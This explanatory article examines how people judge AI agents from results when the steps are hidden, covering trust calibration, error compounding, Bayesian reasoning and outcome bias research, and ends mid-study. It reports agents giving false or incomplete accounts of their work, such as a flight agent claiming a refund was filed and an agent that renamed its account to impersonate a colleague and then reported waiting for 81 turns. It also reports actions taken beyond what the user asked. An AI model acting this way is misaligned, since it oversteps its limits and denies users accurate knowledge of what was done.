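# Judging AI agents by their results when the steps are hidden

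## What does a person see when an AI agent does the work?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as calling software tools, editing files or using websites. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT. A person states a goal in ordinary language, the agent works through the steps, and the person gets a result, usually with a short message about it. Most people don't watch the steps. They judge the agent, and decide whether to accept its work, mostly from the result and the message.

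Advisory systems, which are older and better understood than agents, recommend an action and leave the person to take it. A navigation app, for example, proposes a route, and the driver can take a different one. Most of what researchers know about trust in AI comes from these systems. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks they might give to an agent. They point out that earlier studies mostly kept the human as the decision maker, and that handing over a whole task is "a different act from taking advice".

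Much of the difference between an AI that recommends and an agent that acts is timing. A bad recommendation does no harm until someone follows it, and the person can weigh it first. An agent has already sent the email or paid the bill when the person looks. It has also made many smaller choices, some of which the person never knew were choices. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for office work. An agent that fills in a spreadsheet picks the columns, filters the rows and writes the formulas before the user sees any numbers. The user can click a cell to see its formula, but checking a thousand cells this way would be tedious.

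People react differently when an agent acts for them than when it only makes a recommendation. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks. On a five-point scale, they rated their trust in the agent at 3.95 when it recommended one of three internship offers and 3.10 when it wrote and sent an email to a professor. Their wish that the agent ask before acting rose from 2.50 for the recommendation to 4.65 for the email. All 20 named the missing confirmation step as a risk of the email task, including one who had told the agent to send the message but still thought it should have stopped first. Some of the drop in trust may reflect the quality of the work, since the students also rated the email task as less successful (3.70 against 4.70). But quality doesn't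 seem to explain the stronger wish for approval, because most of the students found the email's content adequate or good.

### An invented example: moving a flight

Suppose a traveller has a ticket for Thursday and now needs to fly on Friday. (The case is invented, and so are its numbers.) The traveller asks an agent to move the flight, keep the fare refundable, spend no more than $400 on the new ticket and claim a refund for the old one. The agent has access to the traveller's airline account and bank card. It takes these steps:

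1. It opens the Thursday booking and reads the fare rules.
2. It searches for Friday flights and drops those above $400.
3. It picks a flight at $372 from the fares that the airline labels refundable.
4. It cancels the Thursday ticket.
5. It buys the Friday ticket.
6. It fills in the airline's refund form for the old ticket and submits it.
7. It writes to the traveller: the flight is now on Friday at 9:40, the fare was $372 and is refundable as travel credit, and the refund claim for the old ticket is in.

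An advisory system would have stopped after step 3 so the traveller could look at the fare and decide whether to buy, but here the traveller sees step 7.

It is easy to confuse the agent's process, the outcome, the agent's report and what the traveller checks. The *process* is the decisions and actions the agent took during the task. The *outcome* is the state of the world when the task ends, including which tickets exist, how much was charged to the card, and whether the airline holds a refund claim. *Verification* means checking the outcome against evidence that does not come from the agent's own report, such as the airline's record of the booking.

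A person who wants to know how an agent did its work needs a *trace*, a record of the agent's steps that a person or program can read afterwards. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers who test agents, uses a flight booking to distinguish the trace from the outcome. An agent may end its trace by stating that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a good test of a shopping agent checks for the order itself, since a confirmation page can appear even if no order was placed.

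In the invented case something has gone wrong in each of the gaps between these four things.

In steps 4 and 5, the agent cancelled the old ticket before buying a new one. For about a minute the traveller had no seat, and another customer could have bought the last affordable one. Nobody did, so the traveller's account looks the same as if the agent had bought the new ticket first, and inspecting the bookings won't reveal the risk it took. If the traveller had forbidden the agent to cancel first, this would be a *corrupt success*, in which an agent reaches the required end state by steps that break a rule or misinform the user.

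(An unexpected process is not always a worse one. Anthropic mentions a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" as written, because the model had found a loophole in the airline's policy. The solution was better for the user than the one the test's designers had in mind.)

The agent's report is wrong about the refund. The airline's website had logged the agent out and responded to the refund form with an error page, which the agent treated as a receipt. The agent told the user it had filed a claim, but no claim exists. Researchers call this a *false success* because the agent reports the task as done when it is not. It is also a *silent failure*, an error that gives the user no sign that anything went wrong.

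Reports can also mislead by leaving things out. In a study by Pochampally and colleagues, 20 students asked OpenClaw for a two-day schedule. The schedule was fine, but the agent also wrote a file to their folder. Eight students expressed surprise at the file, and one complained that the agent had "failed to mention" it.

The last gap is between what the agent reports and what the traveller checks. The traveller opens the airline's app, sees Friday, 9:40 and $372, and closes it. This verifies the date and price, since the evidence comes from the airline, but the remaining error is in the fare conditions. The new ticket is refundable only as credit for another flight, and the traveller wanted the option of getting money back. The agent's message and the airline's fare page both include this condition, but the traveller skimmed the message and never opened the fare page.

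The traveller is content, even though the agent made three errors. The traveller will notice the missing refund in a few weeks, when no money arrives. The travel credit will matter only if the Friday trip falls through too. The early cancellation will probably never come up, and the traveller may well remember the agent as having done a good job.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether the traveller should have looked harder depends partly on how good the agent is at this kind of job. The usual vocabulary for this question is older than language models and comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on trust between people and on the use of automated equipment, and defines trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent, whether human or machine, expects it to help them reach their goals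 in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. With an AI agent, it is whether the person accepts, checks or refuses the agent's work.

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do, which for an AI agent means how reliable it is on the kind of task in question. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and undertrust falls short of them. Lee and See, who call undertrust "distrust", give physical examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted an automated navigation system and did not step in when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills undertrusted automated controllers and rejected them, which put the potential benefits at risk.

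How much a person should trust an agent depends on the kind of task. Suppose the flight agent gets the date right in 99 rebookings out of 100 but files the refund claim properly in only 70. A traveller who trusts it "about 85 percent" for everything trusts it too much on refunds and too little on dates, and will check dates when refunds need checking more. Lee and See say trust has high functional specificity when it follows a system's separate abilities. They also describe poor resolution, where large differences in what a machine can do produce only small differences in how much a person trusts it. An agent that reports every task in the same confident tone probably makes good resolution harder.

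Lee and See distinguish three things a person can base trust on: performance (what the automation does, and how dependably), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A traveller who only sees finished bookings has plenty of information about performance and very little about process. People do infer one from the other, but Lee and See also cite research on trust between people which found that trust with a single basis tended to be fragile.

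Researchers measure trust and reliance separately because trust is only one influence on reliance. Lee and See adopt an account from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Reliance also depends on workload, the time available, the person's confidence in doing the job alone and the effort of doing anything different. For example, one traveller doubts the agent's message but accepts it because they are about to board a train. Another fully trusts the agent but reads the fare rules anyway because an employer is paying. An observer who saw only their behaviour would wrongly conclude that the first traveller trusts the agent more.

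Neither measure shows whether the agent deserves the trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise chatbot answers, repeats a warning from earlier reviews against treating observed dependence as a stand-in for trustworthiness. Thousands of customers may accept an agent's work unchecked because the agent is very good, but they may also be too busy to check.

### A shopping assistant that recommends or acts

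In *When Interfaces “Act for You”*, Balaskas, Komis and colleagues (2026) compared an assistant that only gives advice with one that also acts, and recorded what people felt and did. They built a mock online shop with a chat assistant and analysed data from 72 people, each of whom did three short shopping tasks. In some tasks the assistant only recommended products, and the shopper did all the clicking. In others it put the product in the cart, applied a coupon if there was one, chose the shipping and moved to the final review page, and the shopper could undo or edit any of these steps. Every participant used both versions.

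The researchers also varied the assistant's messages, this time between two groups. One group was told only what the assistant suggested or had done. The other was also told what the assistant planned to do and, briefly, why. After each task, the participants rated their trust and their unease. The software logged every *override*, when a participant reversed one of the assistant's choices, and an eye tracker followed the participants' gaze.

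| Messages | Assistant | Trust | Unease | Tasks with an override | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Recommends | 3.97 | 3.72 | 33.3% | 177 s |
| Minimal | Acts | 3.61 | 4.44 | 57.4% | 150 s |
| Preview and reason | Recommends | 4.52 | 3.24 | 31.5% | 180 s |
| Preview and reason | Acts | 5.12 | 3.88 | 55.6% | 150 s |

Letting the assistant act saved nearly half a minute per task but made people more uneasy, whichever kind of message it showed. Trust fell when the assistant acted with minimal messages, but rose to the highest level in the experiment when it gave a preview and a reason. Yet people who saw the preview and reason reversed the assistant's choices about as often as those who saw only minimal messages. The effect of the preview therefore appeared in the shoppers' questionnaire answers but not in the log of their reversals, so either source alone would be misleading.

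The paper describes its rating scales as running from 1 to 5, but its table gives a mean of 5.12, so either the description or the table contains an error. The direction of the differences is therefore safer to rely on than their size. Part of the rise in overrides may also come from how they were counted. A shopper can ignore an unwanted recommendation, which may leave nothing to reverse, but has to undo an unwanted action that the agent has completed. Balaskas and colleagues also note that an override can express a change of taste as easily as distrust.

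The shopper also spent no money and could see the cart update on screen, so there was little room for the kind of gap that caught the traveller. Eye tracking showed that when the assistant acted, people who got the preview spent 38% of their viewing time on the chat window, against 28% for those who did not. They looked at the changed cart or controls sooner after an action, but they looked back and forth between the chat and the controls less often, about 9 times per task instead of 13. Balaskas and colleagues take this as a sign of more efficient checking. It could also mean that people relied more on the assistant's own account of its work. The experiment cannot settle which reading is right, because the researchers did not vary how reliable the assistant was.

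## How much does a good result reveal about the steps behind it?

A person who sees only an agent's result has to infer the steps from it. How much they can infer depends on how often the agent goes wrong, how often its mistakes show in the result, and how many results the person has seen. In this section, the agent's work is *sound* if the agent broke no rule and left no mistake uncorrected, and *flawed* otherwise. A result *looks good* if it passes whatever check the person makes, even if only a glance.

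### How step errors compound

Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance that all 20 go right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the agent fails about 33 tasks in 100 even though it rarely gets any one step wrong. At 99% per step, the chance rises to about 82%, and the agent still fails about 18 tasks in 100.

If each of *n* steps goes right with probability *p*, the chance that they all go right is pⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this to calculate the task length at which the chance of success falls to a given level *s*, which is n = ln s / ln p. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right falls below a 50% chance of success at step 35. At 99% this happens at step 69, and at 99.9% at step 693, so small gains in accuracy per step can allow much longer tasks.

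*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies similar reasoning to time, measured by how long a task takes a human. If an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, its success rate has a half-life, meaning that it halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 20 minutes.

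These formulas assume that each step carries the same risk whatever happened before it and that the agent never recovers from a mistake, but neither assumption holds for real agents.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, compared the formula with agents' actual results. They tested 19 models on single jobs and on chains of up to 20 jobs, all done through APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single jobs. If its failures were independent, it should have passed about 35% of the 20-job chains, but it passed 72.7%. The 90% interval is wide, from 45.5% to 90.9%, but it excludes 35%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain could pass even if the agent had failed an early job that nothing later depended on. Wan and colleagues think the rest arises because a model that copes with the early jobs in a given setting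 tends to cope with the later ones too.

An agent's repeated attempts at the same task also tend to have the same outcome. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. When an agent tried a task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. An agent seems to be able to do some tasks and not others, a difference that a single average success rate hides.

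It is less clear how the risk changes during a task. Ord wrote in 2026 that it seems to fall as the task goes on, but Zhao proves that a curve of success against task length can't establish this. Even if each task had its own constant risk, the average risk would appear to fall, because successes on long tasks would come mostly from low-risk tasks.

Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for the coding agent SWE-agent running on GPT-4. Its edits to code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some of this drop may occur because hard tasks produce more failures of every kind. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers planted wrong answers in its history.

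Wang and colleagues use a hypothetical agent to show how much recovering from errors matters. At each step, the agent has a 3% chance of making an error. Once an error is present, it has a 5% chance per step of wrecking the task for good. If the agent never fixes its errors, it has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without wrecking the task. If it has a 25% chance per step of fixing an error, that chance rises to about 60%.

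The same model implies that 57% of the runs that reach step 100 still contain an error if the agent never fixes its mistakes, compared with 9% if it does fix them. So a finished task is much better evidence of sound work when the agent catches its own mistakes.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into the smallest possible pieces and corrects errors in each one. Without correction, an agent that got each step right 99.99% of the time would almost never complete a million steps error-free (the chance is about e⁻¹⁰⁰). Probably few everyday tasks can be split this way. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls the assumption that errors compound independently "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet predict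 which.

### One good-looking result

Suppose the traveller whose agent rebooked a flight thinks, before looking at the result, that there is an 80% chance the work is sound. (Twenty independent steps, each with just under a 99% chance of being correct, would give about this figure.) Sound work looks good only 95% of the time, because the airline's app is occasionally slow to show a correct booking. Flawed work looks good 60% of the time, because the traveller checks only the date and the price. These numbers are invented, and how often real agents hide errors would have to be measured.

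Imagine 100 such tasks. The agent does 80 of them soundly, and 76 of these look good. It does the other 20 badly, and 12 of these look good too. Of the 88 results that look good, 76, or 86%, come from sound work. Seeing a good result therefore raises the traveller's confidence that the agent did the task soundly only from 80% to 86%.

A bad result would have changed the traveller's belief much more. Only 4 of the 12 results that look bad come from sound work, so the traveller's belief that the work was sound would fall to 33%.

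If the traveller now checks more carefully, so that flawed work looks good only 10% of the time, 2 of the 20 flawed tasks pass the check. Of the 78 results that look good, 76 (97%) are then sound.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. With S for sound work, F for flawed work and G for a good-looking result, it reads:

P(S given G) = P(G given S) × P(S) / [P(G given S) × P(S) + P(G given F) × P(F)]

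It is easier to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × P(G given S) / P(G given F)

The traveller starts with odds of 4 to 1. With the quick check, the fraction on the right is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and the odds rise to 6.3 to 1. With the careful check, it is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and the odds rise to 38 to 1.

The top of this fraction can't go above 1, and for most agents it is probably close to that already. Even if sound work always looked good, the quick check would leave the traveller at 87% instead of 86%. The bottom can fall almost to zero, so making flawed work look flawed is almost the only way to learn much more from a good result.

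| Belief before the result | Flawed work looks good 95% of the time | 60% of the time | 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 86% | 97% |
| 95% | 95% | 97% | 99% |

In the 95% column, flawed work looks good just as often as sound work, so the traveller learns nothing from the result. This happens when the traveller relies on a message that the agent words the same way whether or not the refund claim went through.

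Doctors face the same problem when they interpret tests. *The First Positive*, an article on medical testing, considers a disease that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false alarm, a positive result makes the disease certain. If it gives a false alarm for just 1 healthy person in 13,000, a positive result means only a 4.9% chance of disease. If it also misses a tenth of the real cases, the chance falls only slightly, to 4.5%. False alarms have such a large effect here because the disease is so rare. For an AI agent, a flawed result that looks fine is the equivalent of a false alarm, but the effect is smaller if the agent's work is usually sound.

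### A run of good results

A mediocre agent can complete 20 tasks without a failure. If an agent fails at rate *f* and the tasks are independent, it completes all 20 with probability (1 − f)²⁰. For an agent that fails one task in ten, that probability is 12%.

The usual way to put a limit on the failure rate is to find the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance. For 20 tasks that rate is about 14%. Statisticians call this an upper bound at 95% confidence, and for *n* tasks without a failure it is:

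upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 tasks in a row without a failure. For larger numbers of tasks, 3/n is a good approximation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for more than 30 patients. Surgeons at the time were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications.

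Higher standards require an impractical number of tasks. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million tasks without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini discussed this kind of difficulty for software in critical roles in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and noted that developers usually don't rigorously demonstrate that such software is dependable enough.

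The 14% is an upper limit, and a best guess would be lower. Someone who starts out thinking every failure rate is equally likely should, after 20 clean tasks, estimate a 1 in 22 chance, or 4.5%, that the next one fails. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to very low and very high rates and leads to an estimate of 2.4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should use what they already know, because these supposedly neutral assumptions conflict. It also argues that a deliberately cautious upper bound can backfire when used in a later decision. For an agent, prior knowledge could include its record with other users on the same kind of task.

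The bound also assumes that the 20 tasks are independent trials. Wan and colleagues had to address the same assumption for some chains that no model passed. They were bounding the chance of success rather than failure, but the arithmetic is the same. Each of the 19 models tried a chain five times, for a total of 95 failures. If these were independent trials, the upper bound on the pass rate would be about 3%. But attempts by one model resemble each other, and counting each model as a single trial raises the bound to 14.6%. Some of the models also share a training lineage, and counting only the roughly seven independent lineages raises it to 34.8%. Similarly, 20 rebookings on one airline's website may be worth far fewer than 20 independent trials as evidence that an agent can rebook flights.

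### Failures that never show

The calculations so far assume that every failure is visible, but in practice some may go unnoticed. If a person notices only half of all failures, an agent that fails 28% of the time has a visible failure rate of 14%, so 20 tasks without a visible failure can't rule out failure rates up to about 28%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 598 such tasks instead of 299. More generally, if a person notices a share *v* of failures, the earlier bound must be divided by *v*.

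When *v* is small, the record puts no bound on the failure rate. If only one failure in ten is visible, an agent that fails *every* task still has a 12% chance of getting through 20 tasks without a visible failure. That chance is too high to rule out even this agent at 95% confidence.

A person also can't work out *v* from the record, because it contains only the failures they noticed. They have to verify some of the tasks. If 20 randomly chosen tasks all pass a thorough check, the bound falls back to 14%. Someone who only glances at the results would need about 40 tasks to reach the same bound, if a glance catches half the failures.

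Some bad steps, like cancelling the traveller's old ticket before buying the new one, usually cause no failure. Suppose cancelling first loses the passenger's seat once in every 200 rebookings. An agent that always cancels first would still have a 90% chance of completing 20 rebookings without losing a seat, and its record would then match that of an agent that always buys first.

### Which step deserves the credit?

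In machine learning, *credit assignment* is the problem of tracing a result back to the steps that caused it. A single verdict on a long task is a poor guide to which steps were wrong. The task above has 20 steps, each of which can be right or wrong, so there are 2²⁰ possible patterns, or just over a million. If any wrong step ruins the task, a failure rules out only the pattern with no mistakes.

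The result is also weak evidence about any particular step. If each step goes wrong 2% of the time, a failed task raises the chance that a particular step was wrong to 6%, so each step is still 94% likely to have been fine. (The task fails 33% of the time, and 0.02/0.33 is 0.06.) A good-looking result is even less informative. If flawed work looks good 60% of the time and sound work 95%, a good-looking result lowers the chance that a particular step was wrong from 2% to 1.4%.

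The cause of a failed run often comes long before the failure is visible. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In the median run, the original error came 18% of the way through, and the gap between the error and the visible symptom was 67% of the run. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs and rated its own confidence as high in well under half of them, so the exact figures are uncertain. The sample included only failed runs, so it can't show how often similar errors occur in runs that succeed.

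Wang and colleagues describe a case in which the final result would reveal almost nothing about the steps behind it. A user asked an agent to message a colleague, Alex Turner, on the company chat to find out where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A manager who saw only that the server wasn't running might blame Turner for being slow to reply, and would have no reason to look for a renamed account.

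An agent can also go wrong only at the last step. On the 20-job chains that at least some models had passed, Wan and colleagues found that in 77% of failed runs, the agent had done the work correctly in the underlying system but then given the wrong final answer. Nearly all of these runs came from two of the simulated settings, so the percentage may not apply to other work. But a result of "failed" alone would not distinguish them from runs in which the agent did nothing right.

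An agent's confidence at the end of a run doesn't reveal whether its earlier steps were sound. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) compared a model's confidence in its last step with an estimate based on its confidence throughout the run. On a set of very hard exam questions, the last-step figure was off by 44 percentage points on average, even after a standard correction, while the whole-run estimate was off by 3. But the whole-run estimate was only slightly better at telling successful runs from failed ones. Most of the gain came from getting the overall level of confidence right, which doesn't identify the faulty step.

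A person needs more than one verdict to work out which steps contributed to a result. They can compare many runs that differ in only one step, or check the work partway through.

### When results are enough

Results can be enough to judge an agent, without knowing which steps were good, when there are many similar tasks, the errors are visible, and each error costs little. Say a firm has an agent pay 1,000 parking charges a month, and every missed payment brings a reminder letter with a $20 fee. After 299 payments without a letter (and enough time for letters to arrive), the firm can put the failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. The expected loss is at most 20 cents per payment, which is less than the cost of having someone check. If the agent's maker replaces the underlying model, the old record may no longer apply, but the firm can build a new one in about ten days.

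The firm can learn this way because it can tolerate the failures. This method is impractical for a person who has an agent file their annual tax return. Collecting 20 results would take 20 years, and mistakes might go unnoticed unless the tax office checked. Even if every mistake were found, a failure rate of 14% would still be plausible after 20 correct returns. At that rate, if a mistake costs $10,000, the expected loss is $1,400 per return.

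## Why do people judge a decision by how it turned out?

When an agent's steps are hidden, the result is evidence about them, though often weak, as it was for the traveller with the flight agent. But people also judge decisions by their results when nothing is hidden. They think worse of a doctor's decision if the patient dies, even when they know the odds the doctor faced. Psychologists use the term *outcome bias* for rating a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing to what the judge already knows about the decision's quality.

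### The surgery experiments

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man had chest pain and had to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with a reminder to judge "the quality of thinking that went into it".

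The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the decision turned out well. Each student rated both versions of a case, spaced well apart. Many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the true effect may be larger.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it shouldn't, and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored it, but all four had rated the successful decisions 0.29 to 1.43 points higher.

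Perhaps the students suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. Another experiment made this less likely by using bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated taking the $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

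In a further medical experiment, the students were told that the physician had no more relevant information than they did, and that other hospital staff performed the surgery. The effect remained but was small, at 2.9 points on the same 60-point scale. The outcome also influenced the students' predictions of how competent the physician would be in future.

The last of the five experiments was about delegation, so it comes closest to the situation of someone using an AI agent. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine another student choosing between two decks of cards for the two of them. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck was ordinary, with half its cards red, and the other had an unknown mix. The other student drew from one deck, then from the other, and either won both times or lost both times. Participants then said whether they would let this student make two more choices,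 and how much they would pay or want to be paid for it.

Among the participants who read that the student had started with the unknown deck, 13 became more willing to delegate after two wins and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half didn't change their minds. But the student who lost had made the better decisions. The student switched decks in both cases, which made sense only after drawing a black card, because a red card from the unknown deck is a reason to stay with it.

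These samples were small, but the basic result holds up in a much larger one. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 US adults a version of the surgery question, showing each person only one outcome. Participants rated the physician's decision more favourably when the operation succeeded, even though the risk was greater in that version. The pattern was the same when they answered again a few weeks later, but this mainly shows that the answers are stable, since everyone saw the same version as before.

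Toubia and colleagues also had a language model imitate each participant, based on that person's answers to other questions. The imitations approved of the decision whether the operation succeeded or failed, with no significant difference. This is poor evidence that language models lack outcome bias, because their answers may simply reflect more trust in medicine. The imitations were also far more willing than the real people to accept a risky vaccine.

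### Punishing bad luck

The participants in these studies lost nothing by judging badly, but in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) had 266 students play a game for real money. One player, the *principal*, hoped to win a prize, and another could pay to improve the principal's chances. Economists call the second player the agent, but "helper" avoids confusion with AI agents.

The principal started with $7 and won another $6 if a six-sided die landed on a winning number. At first only the 1 was a winning number. The helper started with $13 and could buy the principal up to four more numbers, at 50 cents each. If the helper bought *x* numbers, the principal's chance of winning was (1 + x)/6, so even with all four the principal had a one in six chance of losing. The principal then saw how many numbers the helper had bought and could take up to $4 away from the helper, at a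 cost of 25 cents per dollar. Players changed partners at random after each of the 13 rounds.

The number of purchases fully measured the helper's effort, so a principal who knew it could learn nothing more about the helper from the die roll. Some principals saw the roll before they chose a punishment, some saw it only afterwards, and some could decide whether to look first. Brownback and Kuhn also recruited outsiders online, who had no stake in the game but could pay to punish helpers.

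| Who chose the punishment | Change in punishment after a win | Change for each number bought |
|---|---|---|
| Principals who saw the die first | −$0.67 | −$0.36 |
| Principals who saw it afterwards | about zero | −$0.57 |
| Principals who could choose | −$0.29 | −$0.07 |
| Outsiders who saw the die first | −$0.28 | −$0.20 |

For principals who saw the die first, a win reduced the punishment as much as 1.9 extra purchases (0.67/0.36). Brownback and Kuhn express this as 1.4 standard deviations of effort, where the standard deviation measures how much effort varied among helpers. So a generous helper with bad luck could expect about the same punishment as a much stingier one with good luck.

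Knowing the result may also have distracted principals from the helper's effort. When they saw the die only after choosing the punishment, each number the helper bought reduced the punishment by 57 cents instead of 36. That is a 58% increase, although the paper's introduction describes their punishments as "twice as responsive" to effort. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.08). The evidence that luck affected punishment is much stronger than the evidence that knowing the result distracted principals from effort.

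Punishment made helpers do less when they had already done everything they could. If a helper had bought all four numbers, each dollar of punishment lowered that helper's purchases in the next round by about 0.2 numbers. If the helper had bought fewer than four, each dollar raised them by about 0.12.

Principals who wanted to be fair could have decided before looking at the die, but nearly 90% looked first when looking was free, and 30% did even when it cost them 25 cents. Brownback and Kuhn doubt that this was curiosity, because principals looked most often when the helper had bought none of the numbers or all four, which made the result easiest to guess. They suggest that principals wanted a result that would justify a harsh or lenient punishment.

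The helpers understood the bias better. In another version of the game, they decided whether to show the die to the principal before the principal chose a punishment. They revealed 85% of wins but only 46% of losses, and 64% were willing to pay 25 cents to show a win. Showing a win did reduce the punishment, by about 44 cents. An AI agent that writes its own report also has some control over which results the user sees, whether or not its training encourages it to use that control.

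### Why luck looks like merit

A principal who has just missed out on $6 may be disappointed, or may resent a helper who now has more money. Neither feeling explains why the outsiders behaved similarly, since they won and lost nothing on the die and were always poorer than both players. By Brownback and Kuhn's measure, the outsiders were as biased as the principals, because a win counted for as much as 1.4 standard deviations of effort in both groups. But when effort is measured in numbers bought, the outsiders were less biased, with a win counting for as much as about 1.4 purchases, compared with 1.9 for the principals.

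Brownback and Kuhn suspected that people take luck as a sign of character. To test this, they showed 100 other outsiders single rounds from the game, including the helper's purchases and whether the principal had won. The outsiders guessed how many numbers that helper had bought on average over all 13 rounds, and earned an extra dollar if a guess was within 0.1 of the right answer. Their guesses were 0.16 numbers higher when the principal had won. They believed that lucky helpers were more generous in general, although a lucky roll was no evidence of what a helper did in other rounds.

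People may make this mistake because they treat the result as a clue to what the helper did even when they can see what the helper did. Suppose a helper's average is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, so the best guess is 2. Someone who sees only that the principal won should raise the guess to about 2.4, because generous helpers produce more wins, and someone who sees only a loss should lower it to about 1.6. But someone who also sees how many numbers the helper bought should ignore the result, because it was only a clue to the purchases. In Brownback and Kuhn's model, people still count both the purchases and the result, as if they were independent pieces of evidence.

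This probably explains only part of the bias. If outsiders had punished helpers only for their supposed character, a win should have counted for a similar number of purchases in the guesses and in the punishments. It counted for about a third of a purchase in the guesses (0.16, compared with 0.46 for each number bought) and 1.4 purchases in the outsiders' punishments, about four times as much. The comparison is rough because different people did the two tasks.

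Baron and Hershey suggest other explanations. People may learn a useful rule, that bad results often come from bad decisions, and apply it where it doesn't belong. They may also pay more attention to arguments that the result supports. After a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death seems more important than it did before. To test this second explanation, Baron and Hershey asked students to rate the importance of arguments for and against each decision. The ratings shifted with the outcome when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when the patient had, and Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference. Some people also seem to think of luck as a skill. One participant wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

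People might also judge a decision by its outcome because they are confused about what the decision maker controls. Brownback (2023), in *Outcome bias*, registered an experiment to separate this confusion from blame. A helper buys winning numbers on an eight-sided die for a principal, who can punish the helper. The principal always wins on a 1 or 2 and always loses on a 7 or 8, so the helper can buy only 3 through 6. For half the players, the screen shows the helper's numbers separately from those that are pure luck. If principals in that group still punish a helper for a 7 or 8, confusion is probably not the reason. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, gives no results.

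### When a machine makes the choice

People might judge a machine differently, since it can't be lazy or generous the way a helper can. Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain’t blaming you*, tested part of this. A principal handed a risky investment to another person, who could make the choice or leave it to an algorithm. The principal then rewarded or penalised that person, sometimes before learning the outcome and sometimes after. The outcome strongly influenced the principals' judgments, both when the person had made the choice and when the algorithm had.

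The people managing the money didn't seem to plan for this. They used the algorithm about as often, and took about as much risk, whether or not the principal would see the result first. Brownback and Kuhn's helpers anticipated it better, but their task was easier because they only had to decide whether to reveal a result they already knew.

The principals in this experiment rewarded or penalised a person who had used an algorithm, so the experiment shows less about how they would judge the algorithm itself. The machine does make a difference in some studies. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), people judged a delegator less harshly for a bad outcome if a machine had caused it.

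*The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) asked people to judge a robot directly. The 82 participants, mostly students, went on a simulated military mission with a four-legged robot that was meant to lead them to where a helicopter would drop supplies. On a training mission, the robot followed the planned route across a bridge. On the main mission, it left the route and headed for the riverbed.

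The robot told half the participants that the river had dried up and that it had found a faster route. For the others, it changed route without explaining why. The researchers also varied the result. Half the participants read that the riverbed was dry and they had arrived two minutes early. The other half read that the riverbed had not dried fully, quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed.

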